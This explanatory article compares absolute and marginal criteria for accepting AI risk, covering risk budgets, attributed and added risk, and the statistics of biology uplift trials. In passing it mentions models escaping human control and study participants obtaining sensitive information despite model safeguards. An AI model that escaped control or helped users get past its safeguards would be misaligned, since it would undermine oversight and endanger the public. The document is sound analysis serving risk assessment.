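# Absolute and marginal acceptability criteria for AI risk

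## Two ways to call an AI risk acceptable

An acceptability criterion for AI risk is a rule for deciding whether the harm an AI system might do is small enough for its developer to build it, release it or keep it running. Under an absolute criterion, a system is acceptable only if its risk is below a fixed limit, whatever other systems do. Under a marginal criterion, a system is acceptable if it adds little risk compared with a world without it. AI developers use both criteria, sometimes in the same document, and a model can pass the marginal test but fail the absolute one.

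### Risk, safeguards and safety frameworks

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from international safety standards and gives two examples of regulatory limits based on it. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. A risk figure always needs a period or some other unit of exposure, because these numbers would be meaningless without "per flight-hour" or "per plant-year".

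The easiest way to handle severity is to fix it beforehand. The risk is then the probability that one specified harm, such as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, occurs within a year. The other common way is to use expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for each route of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. With 200 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $10 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $20 million a year.

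Koessler and colleagues use "risk acceptance criteria" to mean any conditions under which an organisation finds a risk acceptable. A numerical limit is one example. Other industries require that a risk be as low as reasonably practicable, that an operator use the best available technology, or that the people affected consent.

Developers reduce the risk from a model with safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that catch misuse, and protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft. Safety engineers therefore distinguish inherent risk, which exists before safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). The public bears the residual risk, so it is normally the risk to compare with a release criterion.

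A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks define their thresholds by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known chemical weapon, and few name a probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement for now, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide releases by themselves. They would have developers use risk limits to help choose the capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. A formula for acceptable risk is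 thus mostly a way to make a developer's reasoning explicit, and few people have filled in the numbers.

A wrong risk estimate is harder to correct for an open-weight model, which is one whose parameters anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases one-directional because the owner of a closed model can open it later, but nobody can close an open one. A developer who serves a model from its own computers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model when an estimate turns out wrong, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

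### The two formulas

Let $R$ be the probability of the chosen harm over the chosen period. The absolute criterion is

$$R \le L$$

where $L$ is the limit. The marginal criterion is

$$R(\text{with}) - R(\text{without}) \le \delta$$

where $R(\text{with})$ is the risk from all sources together if the developer releases the system, $R(\text{without})$ is the same quantity on the baseline, and $\delta$ is the permitted increase. The baseline is the state of the world, or the existing system, with which one compares the new one. Anterola and colleagues write the same subtraction in expected harm: for every route of attack they take the harm with AI, subtract the baseline harm, and add up the differences.

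Neither formula is specific to AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This is a marginal criterion with $\delta = 0$. Statisticians use a looser version in non-inferiority testing, where a new product passes if it is not worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists non-inferiority testing among the methods for comparing the safety of AI systems.

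A new train usually replaces an old one, so the comparison is between two trains, but a new language model joins the models already in use. If the developer uses a moving baseline, which takes in every model on the market, $R(\text{without})$ is the risk of a world that contains all of them. The developer can instead choose a frozen baseline, such as the tools of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found developers inconsistent in stating which baseline they use.

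The words people use don't reliably show which formula they have in mind. "Threshold" and "limit" sound absolute, but in the sample risk threshold from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to do a given amount of economic damage must not *increase* by more than a set number of percentage points. This increase is $\delta$, which has to be measured against a baseline.

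### Total, attributed and added risk

The formula $R \le L$ does not specify whose risk $R$ is. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk, in contrast to a difference from a baseline. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* illustrates a threshold with an organisation that accepts a new AI system because the system's own risk score, 0.18, is below the approved 0.25, without considering risk from any other source. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "absolute risk" in both senses, in one passage for the risk that remains from the company's own models after safeguards are applied, and in another for the level that AI systems impose "industry-wide".

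A limit on one developer's models and a limit on the whole industry are very different rules, so it takes three quantities to describe the situation:

- *Total risk* is the probability of a given harm in a given period from all sources together.
- *Attributed risk* is the probability of harm that would come about through one particular system, even if another system could have caused the same harm.
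- *Added risk* is total risk with the system minus total risk without it. Most of the AI literature calls it marginal risk.

An absolute criterion can put its limit on total risk or on attributed risk. A marginal criterion always concerns added risk.

A system can have attributed risk but no added risk. Williams and colleagues give an example from liability law. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the five companies protects its workers. Each can truthfully say that precautions at its own mine would have changed nothing, since the other four mines would have made the worker ill anyway. No single mine added any risk, even though together they caused the illness. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable.

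Epidemiologists ran into the same problem long ago. In *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Gatto and Campbell (2010) use a distinction from Sander Greenland and James Robins. An etiologic case is a patient who would not have developed the disease when they did without the exposure. An excess case is a patient who, without the exposure, would have stayed free of the disease until the end of the study. All excess cases are etiologic, but a patient is etiologic without being excess if a second cause would have produced the disease later in the study. Attributed risk corresponds closely to the etiologic cases and added risk to the excess cases. Ordinary studies compare people with and without the exposure, so they detect only the excess cases, and Gatto and Campbell warn that enough redundancy can make a true cause of disease look like no cause at all.

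In epidemiology, "attributable risk" is the rate of disease among exposed people minus the rate among unexposed people, as *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* explains. The name is misleading here, because this difference matches *added* risk.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one freely available model, and it creates a 2% chance each year of a catastrophe, such as an attack with a pathogen that the attackers could not have made without the model. A second developer then releases an equally capable model, and half of the attackers switch to it. The release attracts no new attackers, and having both models makes no attacker more capable than having one.

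Total risk stays at 2% because the same people are getting the same help, so added risk is about zero. But half of the attackers now use the second model, so its attributed risk is 1%, and the first model's has dropped from 2% to 1%. Let the limit $L$ be 0.5% and the permitted increase $\delta$ be 0.1%.

| Rule | Figure for the second model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed risk at most 0.5% | 1% | fails |
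| Total risk at most 0.5% | 2% | fails |
| Added risk at most 0.1% | about 0% | passes |

The second developer can fix only one of the two failures. Safeguards that stopped half of its attackers would cut its attributed risk to 0.5%, and the model would pass that test. Those attackers would then go back to the first model, so total risk would still be 2%. The second developer can't bring total risk within the limit, because it was already four times the limit before the release and would be the same without it. Read literally, a limit on total risk would block even a perfectly harmless model until somebody reduced the risk from the first one enough to meet the limit.

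The second model's pass is also questionable. If the first developer withdrew its model, the attackers would all move to the second, so the first model's added risk is now zero as well. Each model passes when compared with a world that contains the other, yet withdrawing both would cut the risk from 2% to zero. The attributed risks here (1% each) add up to the total, but the added risks add up to zero, so nobody could work out the total from them.

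A model can also meet the absolute criterion but fail the marginal one. If no such model exists yet and a new one creates a 0.3% yearly chance of the catastrophe, all three quantities are 0.3%. The model is within the 0.5% limit but fails the marginal criterion because it adds three times the risk that $\delta$ allows.

Added risk falls below attributed risk to the extent that one system can substitute for another. Williams and colleagues doubt that substitution is often as smooth as in the example, because attackers may not know that the other model would help them, switching may take effort or money, and two models together may be more useful than either alone. Accidents may involve no substitution at all. If each of two models independently carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second model adds 0.99 percentage points, nearly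 all of the 1% attributed to it.

Most real situations probably lie somewhere between. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* worked through an example with deliberately pessimistic numbers. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, the first to build one determines the outcome, and each has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe enough. The chance of doom is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points of risk, which a $\delta$ of three points would allow, although by symmetry its attributed risk is a third of the total, almost 30%.

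The result also depends on the period over which the added risk is measured. If a developer releases a model with a 2% yearly risk six months before a rival would have released an equivalent, the early release adds about one percentage point of risk over the first year. Averaged over ten years, it adds about 0.1 points a year, which is the most $\delta$ permits.

### Why people want a limit, and why they want a comparison

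People who favour a limit want protection that does not depend on how anyone else behaves. *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral case with the example of a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. This is still unacceptable if a second laboratory is just as careless. That intuition is hard to resist, but the example is a weaker argument against the marginal criterion than it looks. Leaks from two laboratories are separate accidents, so each laboratory adds nearly its full 1%, and both would fail the marginal criterion if it were applied honestly. The asbestos mines are a better example because all of them really would pass. Koessler and colleagues add the more practical reason that a company that has fixed a limit in advance has less room to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its newest product carries.

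A comparison is attractive because it isolates what the decision changes. If attackers will get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model disadvantages its users and protects nobody. This reasoning underlies clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival's comparable model has weaker ones. Relative risk is also usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, there is little evidence from which to estimate their absolute probability, but one can often tell that one system is more dangerous than another. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for comparison when an AI system replaces an existing process, because the correct answers needed to score either the system or the process may be expensive, slow to arrive or unknowable.

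The advantage holds only where someone can observe the difference directly. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anyone who estimated total damage with and without a new model, then subtracted, could miss an increase of several billion dollars.

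## Limits on absolute risk: what is counted and what must be shown

An absolute criterion doesn't require subtracting a baseline risk, but the developer has to estimate the whole risk and compare it with a limit chosen beforehand. Somebody must first decide what the limit covers. A limit of 1% could apply to one model or to every AI system in the world, to this year or this decade, to engineered pathogens or to any catastrophe. These choices can make the limit ten or more times stricter or looser.

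### Which harms, and over what period

A limit on one kind of accident has to be lower than a limit on several kinds together. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with rocket launches. The US aerospace industry used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but an operator could now run a higher risk from debris if it ran a lower one from toxic release.

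AI developers mostly judge risks one by one, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often have no rule for combining them. The combined risk could be large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, which assumed that companies and governments adopt cost-effective mitigations. The experts still put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for all 24 risks, and above 10% for five of them. At those minimums, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10% if the catastrophes overlap as much as possible and 78% if they are independent.

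The period over which risk is measured matters just as much. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1.05% a year, just over a yearly limit of 1%. A short period can also leave out some harms. Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a 12-month period could end before the harm occurs.

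The developer also needs a rule for which harms count as the model's effects. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as a minimum, the legal "but for" test, under which a harm counts only if it would not have occurred without the model. They would probably also exclude indirect effects, such as the hardship of workers displaced by AI, but would count an attack by a malicious user.

The "but for" test fits poorly with an absolute limit because a model doesn't count as a cause of harm whenever the attackers could have used a rival's model instead. Each of the asbestos mines would escape responsibility in the same way. A developer that applies the test strictly is measuring added risk, even if its policy calls the limit absolute.

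### Whose risk the limit covers

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, define a risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. They think regulators should set it, but since regulators haven't, they want each developer to set and publish its own for now. Each limit then covers one company's systems instead of all AI systems, so applying the same number to every company allows far more total risk.

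Suppose the tolerable total is a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, and ten developers each adopt 1% as the limit for their own models. If each uses its full allowance and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

All ten developers have kept to their limits, yet the total risk is nearly ten times what society was willing to accept. A limit on each model allows even more total risk, as the table shows for ten developers with five models each.

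| What the 1% limit applies to | Total yearly risk it permits |
|---|---|
| All AI systems together | 1% |
| Each of ten developers | 9.6% |
| Each of fifty models | 39.5% |

Ten developers is a realistic number, since *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names nine whose policies contain capability thresholds. The assumption that their risks are independent is more doubtful. The total risk could stay near 1% if the same event, such as the discovery of a flaw common to all the models, would trigger all ten catastrophes, and it would be 10% if no two of them could ever happen in the same year.

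The obvious fix is to divide the total among companies. If ten companies posed equal and independent risks, a 1% total would allow each about 0.1%. Campos and colleagues describe a tolerance as a "budget", but they divide it within one company, which might allow more risk from coding ability, such as the risk of cyberattacks, and less from something else. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a budget among the datasets, hardware and models of an AI system. It warns that adding up the parts may understate the risk of the whole, in which case the budget must also cover the difference. Adding up companies' estimates could understate the total risk in a similar way. An attacker might plan with one company's model and write the code with another's, and neither company's estimate would include the risk from the combination.

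Also, whenever another developer enters the market, either shares must shrink or the total rises. Per-model limits are worse in this respect because every release brings a new allowance. A developer could get a larger allowance by splitting one product into several models.

### From a limit to a release decision

Koessler and colleagues proposed their risk thresholds in 2024, when developers did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A threshold can limit either the level of risk or an increase in it. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, they consider the level. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, they usually prefer to limit the increase, which makes the rule a marginal criterion. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from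 heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. "Absolute" here only means expressing the increase as a number of deaths or percentage points.

Few developers have set a limit on the absolute level of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no developer expressed its risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity. Almost all scored below 10% on how well they defined a tolerance, and Meta scored highest at 22%. Google DeepMind set no explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, because it considered its misalignment thresholds exploratory. An absolute limit would make the most sense for this kind of risk, since there is little existing risk to compare it with.

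Campos and colleagues set out how a developer could turn a risk tolerance into a decision. The developer first builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, with a probability for each step. It then uses the risk model to pair a measure of capability with a measure of safeguards. In their fictional example, an AI model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The tolerance, the capability score and the required safeguards are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. If the developer can't reach the required level of safeguards, it has to stop development until it can. The developer doesn't have to estimate the risk of catastrophe again for every release, but the reliability of the 60% figure depends on the quality of the risk model.

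The developer must show that the residual risk is below the limit, with some room for error. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave out this safety margin, although the EU's code of practice calls for one. If the limit is 1% and the true risk could be five times the estimate, the estimate must be 0.2% or less.

Safety arguments that express likelihood in words are hard to compare with a numerical limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models, and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If those phrases mean 2% and 60%, the remaining risk is at most 0.8%, which meets a limit of 1%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the remaining risk could be as high as 2%, twice the limit.

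### What a fixed limit protects against

The best argument for an absolute limit is that it stays the same however careless a developer's rivals are. Koessler and colleagues worry that if developers may instead take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A fixed limit also stays at 1% however many risky systems people have got used to, whereas a comparison with the current market becomes easier to pass as the market gets more dangerous. Developers can abandon a limit, as Anthropic did when it moved away from unilateral absolute commitments, but outsiders can see when they do. Changes to capability thresholds are harder to interpret. Anthropic's report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Updates like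 these may well be improvements, since a developer with a better risk model should move its thresholds. But an outsider can only check whether a new threshold permits more risk if the developer has stated how much risk it was meant to permit.

A limit on total risk requires someone to estimate the total, which can expose a level of risk that nobody would have agreed to. Without such a limit, ten developers could each show that their latest model adds almost no risk, while nobody works out that the yearly risk has reached 10%.

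A limit on total risk can fail a careful developer because of its rivals, while a limit on the risk attributed to each developer avoids this problem but doesn't cap the total. Google DeepMind acknowledges this gap in its own framework. As Anterola and colleagues note, it expects the framework to protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. Giving each developer a fixed share of a total limit would come closest to combining the advantages of both, provided that developers keep to their shares and the risk estimates include interactions between their models.

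### Estimating catastrophes that have not happened

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these AI risks well. Campos and colleagues calculate that the US aviation limit amounts to one catastrophic failure in 114,155 plane-years. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that regulators can set such limits because aviation has empirical data and well-understood failure modes, both of which AI lacks.

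It would take a very long time to show from a clean record that a developer meets the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that one developer's yearly risk is below 1% takes about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe. Ten equally risky developers would need 30 years to build that record, and by then nearly all of it would come from models that no longer resemble the ones in use.

Attempts to do without such a record have had mixed results. Anterola and colleagues produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biological risk too thin for a numerical threshold. For automated AI research, they proposed a threshold based on the rate of AI progress instead of modelling harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases (structured arguments from evidence about a system's risk) as something to work towards, and acknowledges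 how hard it is to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

Defenders of absolute limits reply that a decision seldom needs a precise probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example one order of magnitude wide. If they are confident that a risk lies between 0.01% and 0.1% a year, it meets a limit of 1% a year wherever in the band it falls. The method helps less when the risk is close to the limit. For example, a band from 0.1% to 1% can't show whether a model meets a limit of 0.5%.

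Breaking the estimate into steps may also help, particularly against wishful thinking. A limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, so Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor about each stage of a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. No single assessor could then easily steer the final figure. But if the stage estimates are all slightly off in the same direction, the errors compound. If each of the five stages has a 30% chance of success, the whole attempt has a 0.24% chance. At 45% per stage, the chance is 1.8%, over seven times as high.

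Ziosi and colleagues raise the harder problem that a safety case can't rule out risks nobody has identified. Leaving out a route to catastrophe always makes the total estimate too low, so these errors don't cancel. This is a good reason for a wide safety margin, and for Koessler and colleagues' advice that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them.

The difficulty of estimating absolute risk is a weaker reason to prefer a marginal criterion when a danger is new, because the baseline is close to zero and the added risk is nearly the whole risk. Anyone who can't estimate the chance that a model escapes human control can't estimate how much the model adds to that chance either.

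### When the total is already over the limit

If Hubinger's estimate is roughly right, total risk is already above 1% a year. A limit on total risk would then block even a harmless model, and even one that lowers the risk. Blocking the model would do nothing to reduce the existing risk, although a defender of the limit could rightly say that the decision is accurate, because society is running more risk than it agreed to run.

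A limit on attributed risk avoids the deadlock and is probably the more sensible absolute rule for a single release. A limit on total risk makes more sense as an industry standard, because it can then also apply to the systems already in use, which cause the excess.

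## Measuring added risk and the meaning of "no significant uplift"

A marginal criterion compares the risk with an AI system to the risk without it, and nobody can observe both. Researchers estimate the difference either by working through what attackers could already do without the system, or by running experiments in which some people have the system and others don't. A finding of "no significant uplift" often means only that the experiment was too small to detect a difference, so it doesn't by itself show that the system adds little risk.

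### Six steps for estimating added risk

In early 2024, some researchers were warning that open-weight models would help people to make bioweapons, run scams and spread disinformation, while others replied that the internet already offered the same help. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought marginal risk into this debate. They wanted both sides to ask how much risk open models add to the risk from existing technology or closed models, and broke the question into six steps:

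1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the added risk, meaning whatever open models make possible or easier that existing tools and defences don't already cover.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models to be low for attacks that exploit software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for such an attack. Attackers also had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models, and defenders can run the same tools first. They judged the added risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software could already produce these, but open image models let people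 with no skill make them of a chosen person, and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released.

The verdict on software flaws depended on the assumption, listed under step six, that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now looks doubtful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model, describes classifiers that block even some harmless cybersecurity work because the model has become so much better at hacking. An estimate of added risk can therefore become outdated even if it was correct when it was made.

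Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four gave no evidence of added risk. The study of biological weapons, for example, did not describe the existing risk or how much open models increased it.

They concluded only that none of the six studies could demonstrate an increase in risk by itself, not that the studies were wrong about the danger. Likewise, failing to show that a model adds risk does not show that the added risk is below $\delta$, as a marginal criterion requires. The framework also leaves out risks that nobody has thought of, and it has no rule for weighing added risk against the benefits of a release.

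### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better a person can do a harmful task with the AI system and the baseline tools than with the baseline tools alone. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment arm, which gets the model and the baseline tools, or a control arm, which gets only the baseline tools. Everyone attempts the same task, usually a safe stand-in for the dangerous one, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

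An uplift trial measures the effect of an AI model relative to the tools the control group has. Most trials give the control group internet access but no AI. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, however, defines marginal risk as the risk from Anthropic's systems beyond the risk from other developers' systems, which a trial can't estimate if its control group has only the internet.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure uplift as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. If 2% of people succeed without the model and 10% succeed with it, uplift is fivefold. They recommend a third arm in which the AI works alone, to show whether the people contribute anything. Ratios are easy to compare across tasks, but they hide the absolute size of the change. An increase from 0.1% to 0.5% is also fivefold, but it adds 0.4 percentage points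 instead of eight. When nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model may have given people a new ability, although in a small trial the zero may just be due to chance.

The word "uplift" implies an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label partly because the evidence does not always show one.

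### What the trials have found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus.

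Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. On other measures the models seemed to help. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

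Similar models helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This is compatible with the result of the laboratory trial, because answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing it. Participants in both arms of that trial found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

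Both trials may also understate what a practised user would gain. In the computer trial, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for help. This may not have mattered much, since uploading more images did not predict success at growing cells.

Developers' own trials have been much smaller. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. An outside firm graded the plans. The institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found no such trial at six other developers. Zhang and colleagues report that trials like this showed notable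 uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

In June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. With groups that small, a standard ranking test reaches 5% significance only if the chemist without the model did better in at most one of the 21 possible pairings. A trial like this can reliably detect only a very large effect, so a negative result would be almost no evidence against uplift.

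Some other evidence in system cards has no control arm. Anthropic had teams of biologists use Mythos 5 to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders guessed that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. These are informative opinions about uplift, but nobody measured what the same people could do without the model. Expert opinions can also differ widely. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

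### Why a small trial that finds nothing shows little

A significance test assumes that the model makes no difference and measures how strongly the results contradict that assumption. A small trial seldom provides enough evidence to reject it, so the trial often ends with "no significant difference" even when the model makes a large difference.

Suppose that 5% of people succeed with baseline tools and 10% succeed with the model. The number of participants needed in each arm is approximately

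$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two success rates, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

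A developer would therefore need about 860 people to have a good chance of noticing that its model had doubled the success rate. With ten people in each arm, there is a 21% chance that nobody in either arm succeeds.

Hong and colleagues ran into this problem despite careful planning. They expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the treatment arm to succeed, and 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculate that, at the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

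If a safety framework accepts a model whenever a trial finds "no significant uplift", the easiest way to pass is to run a small trial. Developers will tend to do this even when acting in good faith, because small trials are cheaper and faster.

### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin $m$, the largest uplift they would accept. They assume the uplift is at least $m$ and reject this only if the results contradict it. To do this, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for $p_1 - p_0$, and the model passes only if the upper end of the interval is below $m$. (The margin $m$ limits uplift, whereas $\delta$ limits added risk.) A small trial produces a wide interval, which makes passing harder under this test.

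In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about ten percentage points worse with models to about seven better. The models would therefore fail a test with a margin of five points but pass one with a margin of ten. A test on the ratio of success rates would be easier to pass. Hong and colleagues put the upper end of the interval for that ratio at 2.62, and Vaccaro and colleagues use fivefold as an example of the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. The trial is reasonable evidence against an uplift that large for those models, tasks and users.

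The trial provided some reassurance, but how much depends on the margin, which researchers have to set in advance because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just above its upper end. Hong and colleagues designed the study as a superiority trial, which tests whether the models help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend registering the design beforehand, planning for 95% power, and replacing claims of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, which check that the effect lies between two limits fixed in advance, one in each direction. A non-inferiority test needs only the limit on the harmful side.

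Stricter margins require larger trials. If the true success rate is 5% in both arms, a trial needs about 300 people per arm for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of five points. With a margin of one point, it needs nearly 7,500 per arm, and putting 15,000 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work is impractical. Researchers can get more information from fewer people by measuring intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, because many more people reach those steps than complete the whole task. They then have to judge how much an advantage at an early step matters for the final result.

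Careless trials also become a bigger problem, because anything that makes the two arms more alike, such as participants dropping out or barely using the model, makes uplift harder to detect and a non-inferiority test easier to pass. When Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, the difference between the arms in growing cells was not significant. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference. A non-inferiority trial should report both analyses. Even a well-run test limits only the increase in risk from one baseline, and a series of permitted increases can add up.

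Not everyone thinks uplift studies should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small trial whose organisers concluded that formal hypothesis testing made no sense for this kind of work. They reasoned that regulators were not asking for a single go or no-go answer and would learn more from a description of how the AI helped or got in the way. This is sensible for exploratory research, but it doesn't help a developer whose framework makes release depend on whether uplift is small, because that developer has to make a go or no-go decision.

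Large trials are also slow and expensive. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to a post by one of its authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The post recommends running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers can run on every model. That schedule works only if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, so it does not suit open-weight models.

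Between trials, developers have to infer uplift from other evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting it from benchmark scores. A developer can also compare the scores of several models directly, as OpenAI did before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is reasonable if the earlier trials were informative, but a series of small trials is a weak basis for judging later models.

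### From uplift to risk

Uplift is a change in what one person can do. Added risk also depends on how many people try, how often they try, and how much harm a success causes. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, for a yearly risk of about 1%. A model that doubles each person's chance raises the yearly risk to about 2%. If the model also encourages ten more people to try, the yearly risk is nearly 4%. An uplift trial would find the same doubling in both cases, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

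Trials can overstate the risk too. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also tested models without safety classifiers, so their results concern risk before safeguards. Safeguards may not lower that risk much, since 89.6% of participants in the computer trial reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

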